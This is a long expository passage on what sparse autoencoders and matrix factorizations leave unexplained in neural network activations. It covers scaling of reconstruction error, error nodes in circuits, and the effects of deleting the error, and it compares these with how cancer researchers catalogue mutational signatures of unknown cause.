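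The theory predicts that features in a small dictionary should also appear in larger ones. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and similar tasks. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger dictionary.

Rare features could account for the shrinking part of the Gemma curve. If all features had equal strength and the i-th most common one appeared with a frequency proportional to i^(−1.317), the features missing from a dictionary of n latents would contribute an error proportional to n^(−0.317), as in the fitted curve. Rare features can't account for a true constant, because a dictionary containing every feature would leave no error. In practice, though, a feature that appears on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the average error, so an SAE gains little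 by learning it.

### Which missing features stay in the error?

Besides its frequency, a feature's overlap with existing latents affects whether it stays in the error. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) examines dictionaries in which no small change lowers the sum of squared error and sparsity penalty. Such a dictionary could always use an existing latent to capture part of a missing feature. This reduces the squared error if their directions overlap, but it may also require the latent to be active on tokens where it used to be off, which adds to the penalty. The missing feature can stay in the error only if the added penalty outweighs the reduction in squared error.

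For this to hold, the negative of the cosine between the latent's direction and the missing feature's direction must lie within the range of

(λ/2) × (s − s̄) / σ²

over the tokens where the latent is off. Here λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, s is the missing feature's strength on a token, and s̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of that strength.

Suppose a missing feature is present with strength 1 on 10% of tokens, so that s̄ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.09, and let λ = 0.1. If the feature is independent of the latent, the range runs from −0.056 to 0.5, and any cosine between −0.5 and 0.056 is acceptable. Now suppose the latent stands for "dog" and the missing feature for "labrador". When the latent is off, there is never a labrador, so s is always 0 and the range shrinks to the single value −0.056. Unless the cosine is exactly 0.056, the dictionary can improve by mixing some of the labrador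 direction into its "dog" latent.

The error can therefore contain features that vary widely while each latent is off, but generally not subcategories of a learned feature. A larger λ widens the range, so stronger sparsity lets the dictionary leave out more. However, Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they assume an encoder that always finds the best latent values, which real SAEs only approximate.

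Dorrell tested SAEs that others had trained on GPT-2 small's activations on web text. The SAEs violated the condition on the error most clearly on computer code, at latents that responded to whitespace. The code contained structure that would have been worth learning if the SAEs had trained on it. A low error on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about what the same dictionary leaves out on other data.

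### Dense structure

Some structure would be left over even if the dictionary contained every correct direction. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simple model of an activation:

h = a·v + b·g.

The vector v is one stable direction, such as one for a cue word that appears in many pieces of reasoning, and a is its strength. The vector g is random variation spread evenly over m other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and b sets its strength. The dictionary contains v and all m other directions, at right angles to one another, so without a sparsity penalty it would reconstruct h perfectly.

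The penalty λ sets to zero every coordinate smaller than λ/2 and reduces the others by λ/2. As m grows, each of the m coordinates gets smaller, and more of them fall below the threshold. The share of the spread-out variation that the code recovers, measured by squared length, is on average at most

√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b).

With λ = 0.2 and b = 1, this is at most 48% for 100 directions, 5.4% for 400 and 0.3% for 900. If the cue direction has strength 1, it keeps 0.9 of that strength in every case.

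Ma and colleagues prove an analogous theorem for top-k SAEs, which keep only the largest values. A numerical example shows why. If 300 coordinates follow the same Gaussian distribution, the largest 60 hold about 65% of the total squared length. With 3,000 coordinates, the largest 60 hold about 14%. A dictionary with many more directions than dimensions can do somewhat better, because some of its directions happen to lie near the vector, but the Gaussian test by Gao and colleagues showed that adding directions helps only slowly.

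Ma and colleagues describe their model as simplified, and the theorem doesn't establish how much dense structure real activations contain, but it does show that dense structure need not be noise. In their example, g represents the many ways of phrasing and arranging the same piece of reasoning, which could carry information the network uses. A constant in a scaling curve would look the same whether it came from noise or from useful information that a sparse code can't represent.

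### Curved features

An SAE gives each latent one straight direction, but some features lie along curves. Shi and colleagues mention days of the week and months, which some models arrange in circles, and the number of characters in a line, which one model tracks along a curved path. An SAE can approximate such a curve with many latents, each covering a short stretch.

If the data lie on a circle and the dictionary uses one latent at a time, with evenly spaced directions, four latents leave about 18% of the squared length unexplained, eight leave 5% and sixteen leave 1.3%. Each doubling cuts the error roughly fourfold, so the error from this kind of curvature approaches zero as the dictionary grows. If two latents can be active at once, four are enough to reconstruct the circle exactly. Shi and colleagues make the general point that curvature alone doesn't imply that some error will remain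 at unlimited width.

Surfaces with more dimensions are much harder to tile with latents. If one latent covers each patch of a curved surface with D dimensions, the error falls with the number of latents n roughly as n^(−2/D). For D = 16, doubling the dictionary removes only about 8% of the error. Latents used for tiling are also unavailable for rare features.

Zaher and colleagues separated the effects of dimension and curvature using 150 artificial surfaces, which had 4 to 16 dimensions and varied independently in curvature. They used SAEs with 256 to 4,096 latents, 32 of them active, to reconstruct points on each surface. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell as latents were added, and curvature alone for 9%. For the error left by the largest SAEs, curvature alone accounted for 51% of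 the variation and dimension for 23%. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

In the Gemma models, layers with higher estimated curvature and dimension also had higher fitted constants. This evidence is limited because it covers only three layers per model, and curvature and dimension tend to rise together in real networks. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist in an infinitely large dictionary.

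### Training and encoder failures

Some of the error comes from imperfect training. Many latents in a large dictionary can be dead, meaning that they stop activating and so contribute nothing to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead when they took no precautions, but they cut the share to 7% in a 16-million-latent SAE by changing the starting values and the training loss. They also note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive in the dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained for Claude 3 Sonnet.

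Shrinkage probably explains little of the error in newer designs. A reconstruction that had the right direction but was 10% too short would have a squared error of only 1% of the original's squared length.

The encoder may also activate the wrong latents or give them the wrong values, even when the dictionary contains suitable directions. Engels and colleagues tested this with inference-time optimisation, which keeps the learned directions but replaces the trained encoder with a search that builds up each activation's latent values step by step, using the same number of active latents. The search reduced the total FVU by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They suggest that it fixed easy problems such as shrinkage.

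If the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error, as they propose, this result implies that bad choices by the encoder aren't its main source, because a better search should have reduced it. Errors in the learned directions or the limit on active latents could be responsible instead. However, the search was greedy and may have missed better combinations of latents.

### Removing the remainder or moving it

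Engels and colleagues also tried to predict the error at layer 20 from the outputs of SAEs on the parts of the network that feed into that layer. These accounted for 6–10% of the total error and 4–14% of the nonlinear error. A researcher who traces a computation through several layers could use these predictions to reduce the unexplained part at layer 20. But the earlier SAEs have reconstruction errors of their own, which the explanation would still leave out.

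A more radical option is to decompose the network's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training, in place of its activations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, do this with a method called adversarial parameter decomposition. They write each weight matrix W as

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

Each term u_c v_cᵀ, called a subcomponent, is a matrix that reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The matrix Δ contains whatever the subcomponents leave out, so the subcomponents and Δ always add up to the original weights.

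An exact sum would be of little use if every subcomponent mattered on every input, so the method also estimates which subcomponents matter for each token and is trained to keep their number small. To check the estimate, it removes the others, wholly or partly, and measures how much the output changes. An adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most. This test is stricter than removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once, because their effects might then cancel out.

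Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Shi and colleagues report that the decomposition split about 28 million of these into 38,912 subcomponents. Runs that started with between half and four times as many subcomponents all ended with about 6,500 to 7,000 still in use. In the transcoders used for comparison, the number of live latents grew with the size of the dictionary. The weight decomposition may therefore depend less than transcoders do on the size the researcher chooses.

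It still leaves a remainder, though. Shi and colleagues report that 320 steps of adversarial search still turn up combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal changes the model's output drastically. An explanation of one token that lists only the important subcomponents therefore leaves out weights that can affect the result. The unexplained part is now a set of weights that the explanation treats as irrelevant, rather than a vector of missing activity. Measuring it requires searching for combinations of those weights that change the output, whereas missing activity can be measured by subtracting the reconstruction from the original.

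The method also has not yet reached the scale of the SAE studies. Gemma 2 9B has more than 100 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. They found the subcomponents highly interpretable and used them to edit how the model predicts emotions, but they write that understanding how networks compute with their parameters will take more work.

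## Does the model use what the decomposition leaves out?

Language models use some of what SAEs leave out, but the share of variance missing poorly predicts how much they use. In one model, deleting errors that made up 1–15% of the variance severely disrupted performance on a grammar task. In another, researchers scrambled the direction with the most variance at nearly every token, and the output hardly changed.

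Whether the model uses what the decomposition leaves out can depend on the direction of the error. Suppose the later layers respond to an activation only through its component along one direction g, which has length 1. An error e then changes their response by g·e. An error of length 0.1 along g changes the response by 0.1, while an error of length 10 at right angles to g changes nothing, even though its squared length is 10,000 times as large.

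### Two deletions

An activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its error, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction deletes the error. This tests whether the model can do without the error, but not what the error could do alone. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) therefore includes a second test, which replaces each activation with the average activation plus the error.

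They used GPT-2 small and the name-completion task mentioned earlier, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They measured how much higher the model's log-probability is for "Mary" than for "John", a difference that averages about 3.3. The sufficiency score is the share of this difference that remains when only the reconstruction is kept. The necessity score is close to 1 if keeping the error preserves no more of the difference than keeping the average alone.

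Suppose the difference is 3.3 in the full model, 3.0 with the reconstruction, 0.3 with the average alone, and 0.9 with the average plus the error. Sufficiency is 3.0 / 3.3, or 91%. Necessity is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) / (3.3 − 0.3), or 80%. Deleting the error lowers performance by 9%, yet adding the error to the average restores 20% of what averaging removed. This would suggest that the reconstruction and the error partly duplicate each other, which splicing alone would not have shown.

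### Is the error worse than random noise?

Almost any change to an activation changes the output a little, so the effect of deleting the error needs a baseline. In 2024, Wes Gurnee used random noise as the baseline in GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Gurnee replaced each activation with either the SAE's reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the original. Depending on the layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

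Shrinkage did not account for the gap. Errors that build up across a text did not account for it either, because the gap remained when Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token. Individual reconstructions varied a lot around the averages, though, from doing no more damage than typical noise to doing far more.

Random noise is a lenient standard. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 entries. If the later layers were sensitive to only 77 directions, noise spread evenly over all directions would have about 10% of its squared length in those 77. An error that resembled real activations could have much more of its squared length there.

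Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, therefore generated random vectors with the same pattern of variances and correlations as real activations. They drew two of these vectors and moved the activation along the difference between them. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier moved activations towards a single random vector, but this also subtracts part of the original activation, which does extra damage and makes the comparison unfair.

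Lee and Heimersheim reproduced Gurnee's gap between the damage from noise and the damage from the SAE error when they used the original noise. When they used their own noise, the damage was generally much closer to that of the SAE error. The two were nearly equal at layer 6 but still differed considerably at other layers.

The two results are compatible. Gurnee found that the error lies in directions the model is sensitive to. Lee and Heimersheim found that ordinary variation in activations lies in such directions too. Deleting the error is therefore harmful, but only roughly as harmful as a typical change of the same length. Both results come from one small model and rest mainly on averages.

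The damage from an error also grows unevenly with its size. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually lengthened their perturbations, the predictions typically barely changed at first, then changed more steadily. Two errors that are each harmless alone could therefore do damage when combined.

Synthetic activations built from SAE latents lack this initial plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that they did not behave like real activations, even when the researchers matched statistical and geometric properties of the latents. A list of latents with realistic strengths therefore leaves out something that affects how the model responds.

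### Error nodes in circuits

Average damage across ordinary text doesn't show whether a particular behaviour depends on the error. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For example, the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do". The researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and treated each latent and each error as a node. They then searched for a circuit, a small set of nodes that accounts for the behaviour.

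To score a circuit C, they set all nodes outside it to their average values and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough for most of the performance. When the researchers removed the errors from the residual stream, however, performance suffered badly and could not recover however many latents they added. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. The difference makes sense, because the residual stream accumulates what all the earlier layers have written, whereas an attention or MLP output is one layer's contribution.

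The error nodes weren't enough on their own either, since deleting a few latents from the circuit eliminated the model's performance even with every error left in place. The model needed both the latents and the residual stream's errors for this task.

Many circuit experiments leave the error in place throughout. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) follows the usual practice of adding the original input's error back as a fixed term, much as error nodes do in attribution graphs. This lets researchers study the latents without disturbing anything else, but a circuit can then appear to explain a behaviour that the model would lose without the error.

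### Restoring what the error helped compute

Researchers later repeated the deletion on a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, with sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Of the 50,538 sentences, they kept only the 16,433 on which the model was confident. Faithfulness is unstable when the model gives the two verb forms similar probabilities, because the denominator is close to zero. When they averaged out the residual stream's errors at the last token in all but the final two layers, faithfulness fell to 0.13.

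They then left the errors deleted but restored some latents to their values in an undisturbed run. Restoring about 25 of the most important latents in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to between 0.75 and 0.85. This suggests that the model uses the errors in earlier layers to compute those latents. They proposed that the errors contain intermediate steps, spread over several layers, that no single layer's SAE picks up.

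The restoration doesn't establish that account, because the restored values came from a run with the errors intact and so already contained whatever the errors had contributed. Ordinary features that the decomposition missed would produce the same recovery if they were stored in the error and used by later layers.

A more deflationary objection applies if only the part of the error that isn't linearly predictable matters. Deleting the error might then make the task fail because later layers receive an activation unlike any in their training. The error need not have held any information about the sentence.

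One observation counts against this. When the researchers inserted the error from a sentence whose subject had the opposite grammatical number, the model shifted towards the other verb form, so the error must have contained something specific to that sentence. Both effects could still be present, and the researchers did not test the two parts of the error separately.

It is also uncertain which layers' errors matter most. Deleting the errors from layers 11 to 18 cut faithfulness to about 0.3, while deleting them from short runs of early layers did little damage. But later parts of a model can compensate for earlier deletions, so the early-layer results may understate how much the model normally relies on those errors.

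Some researchers avoid the problem by going back to neurons, which leave no reconstruction error. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the same grammar benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B. They chose neurons inside the MLPs and ranked them with a better method, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly the full effect. Marks and colleagues had needed around 1,500 neurons for half the effect in their smaller model. Researchers still have to work out what each of the 200 neurons does.

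### A small part that carries the answer

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) found that the remainder holds most of the variance in the model's activations, but the much smaller part captured by the decomposition has more effect on what the model reports. The researchers worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For every token in the vocabulary, they computed the direction in activation space that, averaged over many texts, most directly raises the chance that the model will produce that token now or later. An activation's J-space component is the part that a few of these directions can reconstruct, and the remainder is the rest.

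To get a vector for a concept such as soccer, the researchers recorded the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. A combination of 16 token directions reproduced a median of only 6–7% of such a vector's variance. The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they replaced the chosen item's vector with another item's.

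| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| The token directions themselves | 88% of trials |
| The J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remaining 93% or so | 5% |

Even the 5% seems to have depended on the J-space. When the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

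The researchers rescaled every change to the same length, so these figures compare the two parts' directions, not their natural strengths. A component with 6.5% of the squared length has about 25% of the vector's length, while the remainder has about 97%, so rescaling enlarged the component nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison also favored the token directions because the researchers had selected them for their effect on the model's words.

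A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the J-space component matters for more than naming things. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider without saying so. When the researchers swapped the token directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They then built vectors for unstated steps like this one from other prompts, without using the token directions. The J-space component held roughly 10–15% of the variance of these vectors. Swapping it changed the answer to match the new step on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When the researchers held the J-space fixed, swapping the remainder changed the answer in this way on 6%.

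The model may still use the remainder. The researchers gave it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text.

Deleting the ten strongest token directions at each position also affected some tasks much more than others. The most extensive deletion reduced accuracy on the two-step questions to near zero but left sentiment classification and multiple-choice questions almost unaffected. So whether the remainder matters depends on the task, even with the same model and decomposition.

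### A large part that the model ignores

An ordinary SAE has no way of knowing which parts of an activation matter to later layers, because its training rewards only an accurate copy and few active latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the reward. Their end-to-end SAE feeds its copy through the rest of the model and learns to minimise

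KL divergence between the original and spliced outputs + sparsity penalty.

No term rewards it for matching the activation. A second version also has to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. The researchers compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damaged its predictions by similar amounts:

| What the SAE learned to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in loss |
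|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained SAE needed fewer than half as many active latents as the ordinary one for the same loss, although its copies of the activations were much worse. For tokens after the first, the copies had on average only 31% of the original activation's length. Even if they had pointed in exactly the right direction, the squared error would have been at least (1 − 0.31)², or 48%, of the original's squared length. Worse copies could still give the same loss partly because the model normalises the residual stream before reading it, so later layers can largely undo a change in length.

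However, a small increase in loss doesn't prove that the original model ignored the missing part. Braun and colleagues warn that the copy may produce the same output through different computations in the later layers. The output-trained SAE did change the later activations much more than the ordinary SAE did, so they built the second version.

Lee and Heimersheim give another reason for caution. They expected the latents of end-to-end SAEs to affect the output more strongly than those of ordinary SAEs, but found that they did not. Training on the output makes the reconstruction as a whole more useful, but doesn't strengthen the effect of each latent.

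A test on the original model avoids the problem of alternative routes. Braun and colleagues took the direction along which layer 10 activations varied most. At every token after the first, they replaced the activation's component along that direction with the one from another text. The KL divergence from the original output was only 0.01, lower than for any of the other 29 directions they tested this way. Reproducing this component accurately therefore does almost nothing to help predict the output.

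The ordinary SAE still copied this direction. The 593 latents mentioned earlier form a cluster pointing partly away from it, and the SAE trained on the output and later activations had only 2 latents in that cluster. An SAE that left the direction out would have a worse FVU but lose almost nothing the model uses at those tokens. The first token is an exception because its activation has an extreme value along this direction. The second SAE copied that value almost perfectly (correlation 0.996, against 0.262 at other tokens).

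### Does a better copy preserve more behaviour?

The size of an SAE's error may be a poor guide to how much the error affects the model's behaviour. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tested 48 crosscoders, a variant of the SAE in which one set of latents reconstructs several sets of activations. The researchers put each reconstruction into a model trained to call software tools and counted correct calls. The correlation between reconstruction error and the change in performance was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.36.

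With all 48 reconstructions, the model also did better at the task than with its own activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a similar effect on ordinary text prediction, where splicing in the reconstruction lowered the loss below the original model's. The loss still fell, by 0.206, when the layer was chosen using the model's top prediction instead of the correct token.

If deleting the error improves the model's predictions, the error must have been influencing them. One interpretation is that the SAE filters out noise, but someone who wants to understand why the model makes mistakes would still need to know what the error contained.

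A small error also doesn't guarantee that the latents' effects can be added together. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, removed different combinations of a prompt's 16 most active latents and tried to predict the result from the latents' separate effects. They held everything else fixed, including the reconstruction error. Across six SAEs at one layer of Gemma 3 1B, a prompt's FVU was almost unrelated to how often the predictions got the direction of the change wrong, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.01 for three tasks. A direct measure of how far the effects departed from addition correlated more strongly with how often this happened, between 0.27 and 0.43.

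These weak correlations might be peculiar to the models and tasks, but *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that the size of the error does not, in general, determine whether the model uses what is left out. Two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active latents and still preserve different information. Suppose one SAE reconstructs the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) as (1, 0) and (0, 0.5), and another reconstructs them as (0.5, 0) and (0, 1). Each uses one latent per activation and has an FVU of 0.25. If the model's choice of verb depends only on the first entry, the first SAE preserves everything relevant to that choice, while the second loses half of the signal.

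A researcher who knew only the FVU couldn't tell the SAEs apart. The FVU is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular behaviour depends only on the latents or also on the error. To find out, the researcher has to delete the error while the model performs that behaviour.

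## How have matrix factorization studies treated factors they could not explain?

Researchers who factorized the activations of AlphaZero, a chess program, and of several language models found factors they could not explain. They suggested possible reasons but did not pursue them far. Cancer researchers use the same mathematics to find patterns of mutation, and their public catalogue gives each unexplained pattern its own entry, which they revise as evidence comes in.

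### AlphaZero's chess factors

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) first trained probes to look for human chess concepts in the network's activations. They then tried NMF, which doesn't need a list of concepts.

AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks of layers. After each block, each of the board's 64 squares has a vector of 256 activations. The researchers took 10,000 positions, which gave 640,000 vectors per block, and approximated each vector as a weighted sum of 36 factors. Each block had its own 36 factors, making 720 in total. To interpret a factor, they drew its weights on a chessboard for 50 randomly chosen positions and looked for a pattern.

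McGrath and colleagues could interpret some factors. Two corresponded to the diagonal moves available to the player and to the opponent, though in the first layer they covered only moves of up to three squares. Another, in layer 3, corresponded to the number of the opponent's pieces that could move to each square. McGrath and colleagues presented a few such examples and put the full set online. They wrote that most factors in the later layers remained unexplained, but did not say how many.

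They gave three possible reasons why they could not explain some factors. They might have chosen the wrong number of factors. The drawings might mislead, because they rely on the assumption that the activations at a square describe that part of the board, which the network's design encourages but does not enforce. Or a factor might represent something too complex to understand without reference to earlier layers.

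Each reason would need a different response. If the number of factors is wrong, factorizing again with a different number might replace an unexplained factor with readable ones. If the activations no longer line up with the squares, the factor may be meaningful but need to be visualized differently. If the factor is too complex, researchers would have to trace how the network builds it from simpler ones. McGrath and colleagues called for methods for such tracing but did not establish which reason applied to which factors.

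They were also cautious about the factors they could interpret. Their interpretations held in most of the randomly chosen positions, but they wrote that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by changing the input. For the factor that counts the opponent's pieces, a researcher could add an enemy rook attacking a square and check whether the factor's weight there increases.

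### Why the number of factors matters

The number of factors changes what is left over. Suppose a layer of three neurons produces the activations (3, 1, 4), (1, 3, 4) and (2, 2, 4). If a researcher allows only one factor, the best choice is (2, 2, 4), with a weight of 1 for every activation. The errors are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Their squared lengths add up to 4, about 5% of the activations' total squared length of 76.

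Two factors are enough to reduce the error to zero. Three factors can also do this, but they could just be the original neurons, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Similarly, 256 factors would be enough to reconstruct AlphaZero's activations perfectly.

A researcher can't tell from the error alone when a factorization has too many factors, because an extra factor can have a weight of zero everywhere and so never has to increase the error. The best number of factors may also differ between blocks, but McGrath and colleagues used 36 for all of them.

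### Two factorizations of the same matrix

Even if the number of factors is right, the factors may not be the only ones that fit. Two different pairs of factors reconstruct the three activations above exactly:

| Activation | Weights on (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) | Weights on (3, 1, 4) and (1, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 4) | 3 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| (1, 3, 4) | 1 and 3 | 0 and 1 |
| (2, 2, 4) | 2 and 2 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

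In the middle column, every activation is a mixture of two patterns. In the right-hand column, the top two activations contain a single pattern each, and only the last is a mixture. Both factorizations reproduce the activations exactly and use no negative numbers, so the data give no reason to prefer one.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics*, explain why this happens. If Z is the table of weights and D the table of factors, then for any invertible matrix Q,

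ZD = (ZQ)(Q⁻¹D).

Without constraints, every factorization therefore has endless alternatives. Requiring non-negative numbers rules out any Q that would put a negative entry in either table, but as the example shows, some alternatives can remain. (Fu and colleagues don't count factorizations as different if they differ only in the order or scale of the factors.)

More data can determine which pair is correct. If the layer also produced the activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the right-hand pair would no longer work, because reconstructing (1, 0, 1) would take weights of 3/8 and −1/8, and weights can't be negative. The data would then meet the condition mentioned earlier, that every factor appears alone in at least one data point.

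Semi-NMF lacks this protection because it allows negative numbers in the factors. The factors (2, −1, 1) and (−1, 2, 1) also reconstruct all five activations exactly with non-negative weights. An unexplained factor could therefore be a blend of two patterns that another, equally accurate factorization would separate.

### Factors in language models

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small. They kept only the largest 1% of each factor's entries (5% for GPT-2), so that each factor involved a small group of neurons. This also excludes many alternative factorizations, though more than one may remain. Random and more structured starting values led to similar average scores, but that doesn't show that they produced the same factors.

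They fitted 100 to 400 factors per layer on just 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written to illustrate 20 concepts. A factor that looks meaningless on these sentences might make sense on more varied text.

To score a factor, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the passages that activated it most, then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five unrelated ones. For each sentence they recorded the highest cosine similarity between the factor and the activations, and they computed

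score = log (average for fitting sentences / average for unrelated sentences).

If the averages are 0.30 and 0.20, for example, the score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. Across layers and models, more than 75% of the factors scored above zero. The rest responded no more strongly to sentences that matched their description than to unrelated ones.

Scoring above zero is a weak test of a description. If a description unrelated to its factor had an even chance of scoring above zero, 75% of factors would pass even if only half of the descriptions were informative. The average scores, which are more informative, were 2.99 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.81 in layer 12, 2.35 in layer 18 and 0.48 in the last layer. The last layer was the hardest to describe, but the scores did not decline steadily with depth.

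Shafran and colleagues discuss the failures only briefly, suggesting that negative scores may reflect noise or biases of particular layers. A poor description of a meaningful factor would also produce a negative score.

Scores generally improved as the number of factors increased, but in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B they got worse. The researchers suggest that there may have been more factors than meaningful concepts in that layer. They also factorized the factors repeatedly, using fewer each time. In GPT-2 small, this merged factors for individual weekdays into more general ones such as "day of the week". There may therefore be no single right number of factors, because different numbers capture different levels of detail.

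The researchers also tested whether the factors could steer the model by amplifying one at a time while the model continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated the text from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well it expressed the factor's concept. The factors did better than SAE features in every layer tested. But in Llama-3.1-8B the average combined score was only 0.10 to 0.45, depending on the layer, even though the researchers kept the best of 14 settings for each factor. A method can therefore outperform SAEs even when many of its factors have little recognisable effect.

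### How cancer researchers record unknown factors

Cancer researchers have used NMF since at least 2013 to work out what caused the mutations in tumours. They sort single-letter changes in DNA into 96 types, based on which letter changed into which and on the letters on either side. Each tumour becomes a row of 96 counts, and NMF approximates the table as

mutation counts ≈ amounts × signatures.

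A mutational signature is a factor that represents a characteristic mix of mutation types. Ideally, each one reflects a single cause, such as tobacco smoke or a faulty DNA repair gene.

COSMIC, the Catalogue of Somatic Mutations in Cancer, maintains the standard list of mutational signatures. Boysen, Alexandrov and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the origins of the mutational signatures in cancer*, counted 146 signatures in the list as of January 2025, excluding known and possible artefacts. The cause of 64 of them (44%) was unknown. COSMIC released new versions in November 2025 and May 2026, and its *Mutational Signatures* (2026) describes the list as a high-confidence reference set that is neither exhaustive nor final.

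COSMIC separates the question of whether a signature is real from the question of what causes it. Each entry has a number, a profile, a proposed cause (which can be "Unknown") and a table of evidence that the pattern is not an artefact. The table shows, for example, whether the signature appears in data from several sequencing centres and whether other studies have replicated it. Both questions remain open for McGrath and colleagues' unexplained factors, since a factor might be unreadable because it is complex or because the factorization put it together badly.

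Researchers require strong evidence before they name a signature's cause. SBS4, the signature of tobacco smoke, is more common in smokers' lung cancers than in those of never-smokers, and it increases with the amount a person has smoked. Researchers have confirmed these links in several groups of patients. Boysen and colleagues note that some signatures remain "unknown" because the evidence for their suggested causes is not yet strong enough.

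### How entries change

Some signatures of unknown cause were later explained. SBS30 had no known cause when researchers first identified it, but experiments later linked it to mutations in NTHL1, a DNA repair gene (COSMIC, 2021). More recently, *Comprehensive repertoire of the chromosomal alteration and mutational signatures*, a study of 16 cancer types, linked signatures of previously unknown cause to inactive repair genes or to cancer treatments. It also found 26 signatures that were not in the catalogue, so the list of unknowns can grow even as researchers explain some of them.

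A signature can also go from explained to unexplained. Kazachkova, Otlu and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and Validation of a Previously Missed Mutational Signature in Colorectal Cancer*, revisited their earlier analysis of 802 tumours with working DNA repair. By convention, a signature is not considered new if a plausible combination of known signatures matches it with a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. SBS_D, which was present in 428 of the tumours, matched a combination of four known signatures at 0.90, so they had cautiously reported it as a mixture of those four.

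Further checks undermined this explanation. The mixture's most distinctive component was SBS18, which researchers associate with reactive oxygen. But the same tumours contained a separate signature that matched SBS18 almost perfectly, and SBS_D's mutations tended to arise later in a tumour's development. The researchers also found SBS_D in three other collections totalling 2,616 tumours.

Earlier studies had probably missed SBS_D because they included tumours with defective DNA repair, which have at least ten times as many mutations. When Kazachkova and colleagues added such tumours to their data, SBS_D no longer appeared. The components that a factorization finds can therefore depend on which data a researcher includes, and this could also be true for chess positions or sentences.

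When the researchers allowed all known signatures into the mixture, the similarity rose to 0.98, but that mixture relied on signatures of defective repair. The tumours lacked both the gene defects and the very high mutation counts that usually come with those signatures, so other evidence contradicted the best-fitting explanation. In May 2026, COSMIC added the signature as SBS111, listing its cause as "Unknown" and noting a suspected link to POLD1, an enzyme that copies DNA.

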